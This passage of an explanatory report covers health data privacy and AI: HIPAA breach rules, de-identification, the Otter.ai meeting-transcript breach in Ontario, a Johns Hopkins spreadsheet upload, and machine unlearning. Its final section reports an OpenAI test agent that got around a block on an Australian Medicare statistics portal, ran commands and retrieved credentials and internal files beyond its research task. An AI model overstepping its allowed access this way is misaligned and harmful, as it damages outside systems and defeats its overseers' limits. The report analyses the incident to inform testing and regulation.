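In 2026 Epic found that some hospitals might not have this evidence. *The New York Times* first reported the problem on 30 September, after Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, disclosed it at a conference. *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, published by PYMNTS, cites the *Times* for an explanation from Epic's security chief, Stirling Martin, that some configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, let a person view records without the access appearing in the audit trail. Epic found the flaws when it used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to test how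 attackers might reach records with AI agents.

Neither Faulkner nor Epic said that anyone had exploited the flaws, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Martin did not say whether an intruder could also have changed records. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) quotes *Times* reporter Christopher Rowland, who said that would be worse because a hacker could remove penicillin allergies from thousands of records, and doctors would not know which ones to distrust. Faulkner said Epic had paused hundreds of projects to work on security. The next day a spokesperson said the development schedule had not changed since August, so the effect on Epic's plans is unclear.

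If a hospital's log doesn't record intrusions, searching it can't show whether anyone viewed the records, or who did. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that someone used the flaw. If its log would have captured 99% of such intrusions, finding nothing in the log reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If the log was configured so that it recorded none of them, finding nothing leaves the chance at 10%.

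A hospital with poor logs can't answer the questions of who received the information and whether anyone actually accessed it. It may never reach those questions, because the law presumes a breach only after an unlawful access or disclosure, and a flaw that someone might have used doesn't count as one. Perversely, it may then report fewer breaches than a hospital with good logs. Patients learn of a breach only if somebody finds it, although HHS can penalise the poor logging separately.

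Michigan Medicine had better evidence. Epic noticed unusual requests for the hospital's records from outside companies, and an internal review found some that the hospital could not confirm were for treatment. The hospital couldn't take the information back, but it knew which patients to warn. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic flags improper access to Michigan Medicine patient records* reports that it is notifying about 551 patients.

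### Notices and penalties

Once the clinic discovers a breach, it has to notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days. A breach counts as discovered on the day the clinic would have known about it with reasonable care, so ignoring the logs doesn't extend the deadline. If the AI company discovers the breach, it has up to 60 days to tell the clinic. When the company is an independent contractor, the clinic's own 60 days usually start only once it has been told, so patients could wait almost four months. A good contract sets a much shorter deadline for the company.

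If a breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must also notify HHS within 60 days of discovering it. The clinic reports smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also notify prominent media outlets.

These thresholds work better for a clinic that loses its own files than for a flaw in shared software. If one faulty update exposes the records of 300 patients at each of 40 clinics, it affects 12,000 people, but each clinic counts only its own patients and can report the breach as a small one.

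HHS bases penalties on how blameworthy the organisation was. The amounts below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), except those in the last column, which are lower caps that HHS announced in 2019 and adjusts for inflation. Each cap limits the total penalties for violations of the same provision in one year.

| Culpability | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap HHS applies, before inflation |
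|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

M3 Insurance's *Compliance FYI* explains that HHS reached these figures by raising the previous ones by about 2.6%. They appear to be current, because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increases, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. In the lowest tier, HHS applies a cap that is below the nominal maximum for a single violation, even after inflation, so an honest mistake costs far less than the headline figure of $2 million suggests.

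HIPAA also doesn't let patients sue for a violation, although they may have a claim under state law. The clinic may pay a penalty to the government, while the patient whose HIV test was disclosed may receive an apology and a letter but no money.

### Removing the patient's identity

HIPAA no longer applies to information once an organisation has properly de-identified it. There are two ways to do this. Under the *safe harbour* method, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The list includes:

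- names, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a postal code can stay if the area has more than 20,000 people)
- all dates linked to the person except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and internet protocol addresses
- social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device numbers
- fingerprints and other biometrics, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

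The other method, *expert determination*, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of identification is very small and to document the analysis. This method can keep details, such as exact dates, that safe harbour would remove.

The booking agent can't use records de-identified by either method, because it needs the patient's identity and when she should return. De-identification matters if the AI company wants to keep transcripts of the agent's work to improve its products. Contract terms that permit this are now common, and Morgan Lewis warns clinics to look for them.

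The result isn't always anonymous. Suppose a data set covers an area of 32,000 people and includes each patient's sex, year of birth and diagnosis. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 200 people share each combination of sex and birth year. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 would affect an average of 0.02 people in a group that size, so a record that mentions it almost certainly belongs to the only person in the group who has it. A neighbour who knows about that person's disease could find the record and read the rest. Most three-digit postal areas have many more people, which reduces this risk, but combining the data with other sources increases it.

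Identifying information is harder to remove from free text and images than from tables. A doctor may write that the patient is married to the mayor, which identifies her without naming her. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), a US privacy group, describes a Google project whose team tried to remove such information but overlooked X-ray images that showed patients' jewellery. Once a data set like this has been copied, nobody can recall it, and an outsider who identifies a patient in it may have no duties under HIPAA.

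### Why health information has its own law

One reason is that a medical history, unlike a stolen card number or password, can't be replaced after a leak. If the dermatology patient's HIV result leaks, the information may still matter in 20 years.

It can also expose her to discrimination, which, like a wrongly refused application, is hard to detect. US law bars employers and health insurers from many uses of health information, but a life insurer can generally take her diagnosis into account, and an employer who rejects her because of it is unlikely to tell her so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center warns that companies already use inferences about people's health to target advertising and set individual prices.

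Fear of disclosure can also make care worse. A patient who worries that her records will leak may not tell her doctor that she drinks heavily or takes illegal drugs, and the doctor may then prescribe something dangerous. This can happen to patients whose own data never leaked, because news of other leaks may make them cautious. It is also a reason to protect records that seem unimportant, since a patient deciding what to tell her doctor can't know which details will become sensitive.

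Disclosing a diagnosis can't be undone and can lead to discrimination, which are reasons to protect it wherever it is stored. Patients also need to speak openly to get good care, but this reason applies most directly to what they tell doctors and nurses. HIPAA follows this narrower reasoning by regulating the people and firms who provide or pay for care.

### Where HIPAA stops applying

If the dermatology patient downloads her chart and pastes it into a consumer chatbot to ask what a word means, HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the copy, because she isn't a covered entity and the chatbot company is working for her, not the clinic. If a receptionist pastes the same chart into the same chatbot, the clinic has made a disclosure that may be a breach, even though the risk of a leak can be the same.

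Another federal rule may cover the patient's copy. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. Such a record must be able to draw information from several sources and exist mainly for the individual's benefit. A chatbot that connects to hospital records and a fitness tracker fits this description better than a general chatbot into which a patient has pasted one letter. Where the rule applies, the company must notify users when someone obtains their information without their authorisation, including when the company itself disclosed it. The rule has no equivalent of HIPAA's minimum-necessary requirement. Some states have their own protections for consumer health data.

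In the European Union, protection depends first on the type of data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, or certain research. If the regulation covers the chatbot company, Article 9 applies to the pasted chart as it would to the clinic's copy. The patient's own use of her chart is exempt as a personal activity, but the company's processing is not.

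This avoids the odd result that a patient loses protection by moving her own file. The protection may still be weak, because explicit consent may amount to ticking a box in an app, and the person who ticks it may not know what the company will do with her records. A company also has to decide what counts as health data. A search for "skin clinic" may reveal an illness, or only that the user is looking for a job there. HIPAA, by contrast, depends on who holds the data, so a clinic can tell fairly easily that the law applies.

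### The argument over looser rules

In December 2025 HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's submission, both dated 23 February, recommend nearly opposite approaches.

The hospitals want fewer and more uniform rules. They ask HHS to withdraw the proposed Security Rule and object especially to the 72-hour deadline for restoring systems. They argue that a hospital rushing to reconnect its systems after an attack may do so before it has found everything the attacker left behind. This is a valid concern, since an intruder who still has access can undo the recovery. But it is a better reason to make the deadline more flexible than to drop the whole proposal, which also covers basic measures such as encryption.

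They also want Congress to let HIPAA override state privacy laws and to remove the remaining special rules for addiction records. Conflicting state laws make it expensive to run one record system across several states, and a doctor who can't see that a patient takes methadone may prescribe a drug that interacts with it. But a single national standard would protect some patients less than their state's laws do now. The addiction rules exist because people may avoid treatment if they fear that an employer or the police could learn about it, and they would still have that fear even though complete records would help an AI tool work better.

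In its submission to HHS, the Electronic Privacy Information Center urges the department to put patient protection ahead of faster adoption. It argues that training models requires large amounts of PHI and gives more people and companies a chance to expose it, and that de-identified data is not covered by HIPAA even though someone may be able to re-identify the patients. It says much less about what patients lose when a useful tool is delayed. If a clinic drops its booking agent for fear of a breach, it may go back to relying on staff who forget to arrange follow-ups, and a missed melanoma check can also do permanent harm.

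The two sides are closer than they look on what duties outside firms that hold patient data should have. The hospitals want these firms, including AI companies, to have the same duties as organisations under HIPAA. They note that the number of people affected by health data breaches rose from 27 million in 2020 to 259 million in 2024, and that most reported breaches involved hacking at organisations other than hospitals. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single attack, on UnitedHealth's claims processor Change Healthcare, accounts for about 190 million of the 2024 total. The figures also come from reports that HIPAA requires, so they mainly describe organisations that already have these duties and can't show how many breaches happen elsewhere.

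The hospitals' proposal would also have to change what HIPAA protects. The proposal refers to firms that hold PHI, but when a patient pastes a chart into a consumer chatbot, the company's copy is not PHI. To cover that copy, Congress would have to define at least some protected data by its content, as Article 9 does.

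## Two hospitals try to recall patient data that reached AI tools

A clinic that sends a chart to the wrong patient knows who has it and can ask for it back. But data sent to an AI tool goes to a company that may have no contract with the hospital and that stores the data on servers the hospital can't inspect. Two hospitals have tried to get such data deleted, one in Ontario in 2024 and one in Baltimore in 2026. A software tool disclosed the data in the Ontario case, while in Baltimore an employee disclosed it to an AI tool.

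### A transcription tool joins a meeting

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients of its liver specialists. Otter.ai, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, joined the call and recorded it without notice. The hospital had never approved the tool. The hospital learned of the recording when Otter emailed the participants a summary and access to a transcript, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital. The transcript covered seven patients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

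The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. While he worked there, he had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy. After he left, the organiser didn't remove him from the invitation, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *An Otter Disaster*, he installed Otter on his own device and used the same email address for the account. The tool could then find the meeting link in his calendar and join without him.

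Neither failure had caused any known harm until then. A person who sees an old calendar invitation will probably ignore it, but software can follow every link it finds. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, argues that the lessons extend well beyond the health sector. Any organisation that discusses confidential matters online could have former staff on its invitation lists.

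### What Ontario's law required

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act covers identifying health information "in oral or recorded form", according to the Government of Ontario. The Act therefore protected the doctors' conversation before Otter turned it into text. The Act's term *personal health information* is separate from HIPAA's *protected health information*, although the commissioner's office also uses the abbreviation PHI.

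The Act places its main duties on *health information custodians*, such as hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories. It calls the people who work for a custodian its agents, a term unrelated to AI agents. When a hospital shares information with its own agents, the Act treats the sharing as use rather than disclosure. The physician was no longer the hospital's agent after he left, so the summary in his inbox had gone to an outsider.

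Ontario requires a custodian to notify affected patients at the first reasonable opportunity but sets no fixed deadline. The hospital wrote to five of the seven patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, and reported the breach to the commissioner the same day. HIPAA would have allowed no more than 60 days from discovery. In its letter, the commissioner's office did not criticise the delay.

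The other two patients had died. The hospital sent one patient's notice to the trustee of their estate. It could not find a trustee for the other patient, so it placed that notice in the patient's medical record, where relatives are unlikely to see it.

### Sixty-five recipients and one vendor

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Responding to a Health Privacy Breach* (2018) tells custodians to retrieve any copies they have disclosed and to make sure nobody keeps one without authority. The hospital first cancelled the tool's invitation so that the tool could not join another meeting. It then told everyone who had attended the meeting or received the email to delete the email permanently from every system and device.

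Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or had never received it. The other 12 had apparently left the hospital, though it isn't clear from the letter when. If some had left before the meeting, they were also outsiders with an old invitation, and the organiser had made the same mistake several times.

Deleting the emails also didn't remove the transcript, because they only linked to a copy held by Otter. A single deletion at Otter could therefore have achieved more than deleting dozens of emails. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete the transcript, presumably because he held the account, but he didn't respond to that request. He did confirm that he had removed all hospital material from his own accounts and devices. That may have included the transcript in his Otter account, but his confirmation couldn't establish whether the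 company still had a copy.

Thirteen months after the meeting, the commissioner's office was still recommending that the hospital send Otter a formal request of its own. It made eight recommendations in total:

| Recommendation | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Ask Otter directly to delete the data | The hospital would no longer depend on a former doctor |
| Delete the email from the 12 leavers' hospital accounts, and contact any who received it elsewhere | The hospital can remove copies in its own accounts without waiting for a reply |
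| Have the privacy office contact outside companies immediately after a breach | The next request would go out before the company has held the data for a year |
| Require hospital-approved devices for work, including meetings | Apps on personal devices would have less access to meetings |
| Audit how the hospital removes access when staff leave, including calendar invitations | It would find other former staff who can still join meetings |
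| Make the host admit each participant from a virtual lobby | The host could refuse an unknown tool before anyone mentions a patient |
| Check the hospital's AI governance against the office's guidance | The hospital would assess and monitor the tools it approves |
| Warn staff that breaches can lead to administrative penalties | Staff would have another reason to follow the rules |

Removing former staff from meeting invitations and using a lobby would have done the most to prevent this breach. The lobby is the weaker measure because a transcription tool may appear under its owner's name, and a busy host who recognises a former colleague's name may let it in. Governance of approved tools would have made little difference because nobody had approved this one.

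Some of the hospital's own measures had a similar gap. It blocked Otter and similar tools on its network, but the physician's tool joined from outside. It also updated its privacy training to include AI, which the physician's training in 2021 and 2022 had not covered. The new training will reach current staff but not people who had already left.

The warning about penalties is also aimed at a different kind of breach. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario imposed its first administrative penalties in *PHIPA Decision 298* (August 2025). In that case, a doctor had searched hospital records for newborn boys so he could offer their parents circumcisions at his private clinic. A fine may deter someone who searches records on purpose, but the physician with the Otter account may not have known that his software was attending the meeting.

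### An employee uploads a spreadsheet

At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, an employee uploaded a spreadsheet about patients to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The spreadsheet covered about 3,182 people treated between May and September 2026, according to WMAR-2 News' *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,000+ patients after data sent to AI tool* (2026). A person chose to send the file, so this wasn't an AI-driven action.

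The spreadsheet may have included patients' names, treatment dates, record and account numbers, departments, medications and the names of the staff who treated them. It contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details. The list doesn't include diagnoses, but someone can often infer one from the other details. For example, a patient who received lithium in a psychiatric department probably has a mood disorder.

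The hospital discovered the upload on 21 September. WMAR-2 News reports that the employee uploaded the file that same day during an internal review, whereas CBS News reports that an internal review uncovered the upload. If WMAR-2 News is right, the hospital could start containing the disclosure within hours of the upload. It had the employee delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. The Ontario hospital had not yet asked Otter to delete its patients' data a year after its breach.

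Deleting a conversation this quickly can destroy evidence. The hospital presumably still had the spreadsheet, but the conversation would have shown what the employee asked for and whether the tool repeated patients' details in its answers. A hospital in this position should save a secure copy of the conversation before anyone deletes it.

It isn't publicly known whether the company complied. Infobae's *Johns Hopkins Bayview advierte a sus pacientes sobre una filtración de datos* (2026) reports that the hospital did not name the platform or say whether it had received confirmation of deletion. Without the platform's name, patients can't look up how long the company keeps uploaded files or whether it trains models on them.

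The hospital would struggle to argue that the risk was low under HIPAA's four breach factors. Names beside medications are sensitive, and the recipient was an outside company that probably had no contract to handle PHI, since the hospital had not approved its tool. The company's system received the data, even if no employee opened the file. A deletion request is also weaker evidence of reduced risk than a confirmed deletion. The hospital began mailing letters to patients on 22 October, within HIPAA's 60-day limit.

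Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, disclosed a similar incident in which someone inadvertently uploaded a file to an outside AI platform in May during an approved research study. The file may have included dates of birth, record numbers and details of orthopaedic care. Loma Linda also asked for the data to be deleted.

USA Health, an Alabama health system, tries to prevent such uploads by blocking transfers that appear to contain PHI from its computers to services such as ChatGPT. It warns staff that uploading PHI to a service without a business associate agreement breaks its rules, even if the service promises to delete the data. The block doesn't cover employees' own phones, which is one reason to offer staff an approved alternative.

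### What credit monitoring can repair

Johns Hopkins Bayview offered affected patients 12 months of free credit monitoring, which alerts people to changes in their credit file, such as a new account opened in their name. This is useful after a leak of Social Security numbers, but the spreadsheet contained none.

Ontario's breach guidelines are more selective. They suggest telling patients to check their bank statements and credit reports if the breach involved financial information or details from government documents, such as a health card number. The Baltimore spreadsheet, as the hospital describes it, would not meet that test.

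The monitoring could still help indirectly. Suppose a fraudster obtains the spreadsheet, calls a patient and claims to be from the hospital's billing office. He knows her account number, treatment date and doctor's name, so she believes him and gives him her Social Security number. If he then applies for a loan in her name, the monitoring may alert her. A warning about calls like this in the hospital's letter could protect her before she gives him the number.

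Credit monitoring can't detect most of the harm that medical information causes. If a patient's employer learns that she takes lithium, her credit report won't change. The monitoring also lasts a year, while the information could embarrass her or lose her a job long after that. It would be more useful to tell her which of her details were in the file, so she could decide whom to warn and what to watch for.

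### Why nobody can prove deletion

A company that restores a deleted database can check that the records are there, but a hospital trying to reverse a disclosure would have to show that no copy exists anywhere, including on systems it doesn't know about.

Backups are the best protection against losing data, but they make it harder to recall patient data. PocketOS recovered its bookings because a copy of its database had survived the deletion. If an AI company keeps similar backups, a patient's record can survive after the company deletes the main copy. The company may erase old backups on a schedule, but until then somebody could restore the record.

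Deleting a conversation from a tool's history may only hide it from the user. Consumer AI services commonly keep deleted conversations for some weeks before erasing them, and longer for security or legal reasons. Retention periods can also change after the upload. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations users had deleted because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A hospital needs to ask the company which systems held the data, when each copy will be erased, whether a subcontractor received one, and whether anyone used the data for training. A written answer doesn't prove that the data was erased, but the hospital can hold the company to it.

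A deletion request can't make people forget what they have read. The former physician could delete the Otter summary, but if he read it and recognised a neighbour's name, he still knows about her illness. Most of the hospital's current doctors on the list were less of a concern, because those who attended the meeting had already heard the discussion.

### Whether a trained model can forget

Patient data is also harder to recall if a company has trained a model on the uploaded conversations. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. An engineer can't erase a patient's record from a single place in the model, because the record's influence is spread across parameters that also reflect everything else the model has learned.

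The most reliable remedy is to remove the record from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this is so expensive that a company is unlikely to do it for one hospital. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that removing a record means retraining only one model. But the developer has to plan this before training, and the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on all the data.

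Methods that take less computation, known as *approximate unlearning*, adjust the finished model so that it stops reproducing particular information. Researchers have often recovered the supposedly removed information by rephrasing a question or training the model a little further. A filter on the model's output has a similar weakness, because it blocks the answer but leaves the information in the model.

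Tests can't prove that the model hasn't memorized patient data either. An engineer might ask the model about a patient in 1,000 ways and get nothing, but someone who already has part of the spreadsheet could prompt it with the start of a row and get the rest of it.

This risk is still probably smaller than the risk from the stored file. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a row in a private spreadsheet may appear only once. A hacker who obtains the file gets every row exactly as the employee uploaded it. Neither hospital's data is known to have been used for training. It makes sense to first ask the company to delete the stored copy and keep the data out of future training, since both are far easier than changing a trained model.

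### What fast containment can still achieve

Containment can still help after an AI company's software has read an uploaded file, which happens within seconds. Most of the harm to patients begins only when a person sees the data or uses it against them. That may not happen for weeks, and deleting the file before then can prevent the harm.

Even an incomplete recall reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose that all 65 people on the Ontario list received the email, and that each of the 53 confirmations of deletion had an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one copy reported as deleted survived would be about two in three, so the hospital could not claim to have recalled everything. But it would have reduced the number of copies from 65 to about 13. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of reaching someone who misused it, the chance of any misuse would fall from 48%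 to about 12%. These figures exclude the transcript at Otter, which the hospital had not directly asked the company to delete.

The expected-loss formula needs a small change to reflect this. It divides errors into those somebody undoes and those that stand, whereas a disclosure can end in several ways. An assessor can give each outcome its own probability, q, and loss, L:

average cost of a disclosure = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃

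The table uses invented numbers for a hospital that asks for deletion after a year and one that asks on the first day.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability if slow | Probability if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes the data before any person sees it | 500 | 60% | 80% |
| A few people see it | 10,000 | 35% | 18% |
| It spreads widely | 200,000 | 5% | 2% |
| Average cost | | 13,800 | 6,200 |

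Acting quickly cuts the average cost by more than half, although it can't guarantee any particular outcome. Cases in which the data spreads anyway account for 4,000 of the remaining 6,200, and the hospital can reduce that part only by limiting what the file contains. If the employee in Baltimore had removed the names, record numbers and account numbers before uploading the spreadsheet, anyone who obtained it would have found it much harder to link a medication to a patient.

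## An AI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking up government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent read restricted files, but apparently no patient records. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

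### From a research question to a break-in

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to its statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company gives such models the kind of research questions users might ask and expects them to answer from published statistics. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

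The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its slow response.

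When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dated it to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on later government documents, puts it around 4 to 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on Friday 19 June. Both dates are right because it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

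Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the spending figure and was still looking for it when it went through the portal's files. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can take actions its developer never authorised while still working on the question it was given.

### Where the time went

The government documents are almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Together with the public announcements, they give this timeline in Australian time:

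| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
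| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it told the government was unacceptable. His complaint about the delay is the stronger one. OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for reports of security flaws, which delayed the first reading of the message by about a day and a half. A phone call to a minister on 10 September could have brought the confirmation forward by at most five days, but it might have considerably shortened the nine days the email took to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

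OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for most of the 88 days. It found out only because its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

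### No evidence of access, or evidence of no access

On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. That assurance didn't hold for credentials, which the company listed among the things the model had retrieved in its statement of 28 September. OpenAI may have looked more closely in the meantime or changed what it counted as a credential.

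The government's early reassurance had a similar problem. OpenAI's agents had also visited the websites of three other Australian agencies. On 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that the New South Wales crime statistics agency's system had returned configuration data and operational logs. It also said it was unclear whether some of the information from Victoria's health department should have been accessible.

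A finding of "no evidence of access" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and gaps in audit trails, such as those in Epic's, can cause a search to miss access. Showing that no one accessed the data requires a record that would have captured any access, and someone has to check that the record is complete.

OpenAI has an advantage here that the victim of an ordinary hack lacks, because it ran the intruder. If it kept every command the agent sent and every reply the agent received, its staff can read exactly what the agent saw. A complete transcript without a patient record would be good evidence that this agent reached none. It couldn't show whether somebody else had used the same flaw. To establish that, and to check OpenAI's transcript, investigators would need evidence from the Australian side:

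- the portal's own logs, compared with the transcript to find commands that appear in only one of them
- network records that show how much data left the portal and which other systems it contacted
- login records for every system that the retrieved credentials could open
- a copy of the portal from before 19 June, to identify any files that the agent added or changed.

The best reason to believe that patients' records were safe is that the portal didn't hold any. Officials said it was separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the logs, but it covers only the portal. If one of the credentials also opened another system, investigators would have to rule out access there too. Albanese was appropriately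 cautious on this point, saying that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, is helping with the forensic investigation.

Aggregate statistics about very small groups can identify people, as de-identified records can, so investigators should check the group sizes in the non-public files before treating those files as harmless.

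### A low-risk task with dangerous tools

Before the run, an assessor would have had little reason to worry about this task. The agent had to read public statistics and report a number. Someone could correct a wrong number, and the error would not affect any patient. Looking up a figure belongs in R0, the safest class in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme.

The assessment would have been right about the task and wrong about the agent. Like the coding agent at PocketOS, this one met an obstacle and used access that its task didn't call for. In IMDA's terms, the assessor also has to examine the action-space, which here included a live internet connection and the ability to send commands to other people's servers. The expected-loss formula then needs another term:

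expected loss = p × [r × C + (1 − r) × L] + u × M

Here u is the probability that the agent acts outside its task, and M is the average loss when it does.

Even a tiny u can matter. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. For a rough estimate, suppose there were 100 incidents and each came from one run, out of a billion runs in total. Then u is one in 10 million. If each incident costs 50,000 to investigate and repair, the extra term adds half a cent to the expected loss of a run, which an assessor would reasonably ignore. Over a billion runs it comes to 5 million, and much of that cost falls on organisations that didn't know the tests were happening.

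Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a rare problem. Testers would need about 30 million runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million. They would learn more from a smaller number of deliberately frustrating tasks, in which the answer isn't public and a copy of a website refuses the agent's requests. The agent passes if it reports that it can't find the answer and fails, without harming anyone, if it tries to get around the refusal.

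OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. This is a stronger safeguard than another instruction to stay on task, because an agent has to contact a server to break into it. But saved pages can't reproduce every query on an interactive database, so the models get less practice at a skill OpenAI wants them to have.

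### If the portal had held patient records

The same conduct would have been far more serious on a system that held patients' records. Services Australia handles personal information on more than 27 million people. For comparison, a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank affected about 9.7 million current and former customers, and one at the prescription service MediSecure exposed the information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail. An agent looking for one spending figure might have read only a few records, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to misuse them, but they would still have been in the company's transcripts for weeks before anyone knew to delete them. If the run was part of training, the model might also have learned from them before then.

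The larger danger would have been the open flaw. Suppose that after the agent's visit there was a 3% chance each day that a criminal would find the same way in. The chance that nobody had done so by the time Services Australia learned of the flaw would depend on when OpenAI reported it:

| OpenAI reports the flaw | Chance that no criminal has used it yet |
|---|---|
| Within 2 days | 94% |
| On day 54, when it had recorded the incident | 19% |
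| On day 83, when it sent the email | 8% |

By day 88, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw, the chance would have fallen to 7%. The 3% is invented, and the real figure could be much lower for a flaw that nobody had made public. It could also be higher. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke's claim that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

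Delay can also destroy evidence. A system that kept its logs for 60 days would have erased those for 19 June on 18 August, six days after OpenAI recorded the incident and more than three weeks before it told anyone. Old backups could expire too. Because the agent could write files, investigators of a patient database would need a copy from before the intrusion to check whether it had altered any records.

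Patients might then have waited even longer for a warning. Australian law gives an agency 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. For Services Australia, that period would have ended on 15 October, 118 days after the intrusion. But according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the national audit office found that the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

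### OpenAI's reasons and the government's response

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not know about the breach when he met Marles in early September, according to Kwon's evidence in LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

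OpenAI had some reason to check first, because it was reviewing an enormous number of runs and many false alarms would have wasted the time of the security teams that received them. But the company couldn't establish all the facts alone, because some of the evidence was in Services Australia's logs. A false alarm would probably have taken the agency a few days of work, while waiting left a real flaw open. Kwon conceded the point and said that OpenAI would now notify organisations even when it has only partial information.

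OpenAI also deserves some credit for searching old runs for incidents that nobody had reported, and for disclosing this one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the hearing that notification was at the companies' discretion. A government that punishes disclosure too harshly may hear about fewer incidents.

The government's rapid review seems to have taken this into account. On 10 November ministers released its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but they haven't published the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The review recommends mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator and a possible new offence for companies that fail to take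 reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare incident minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

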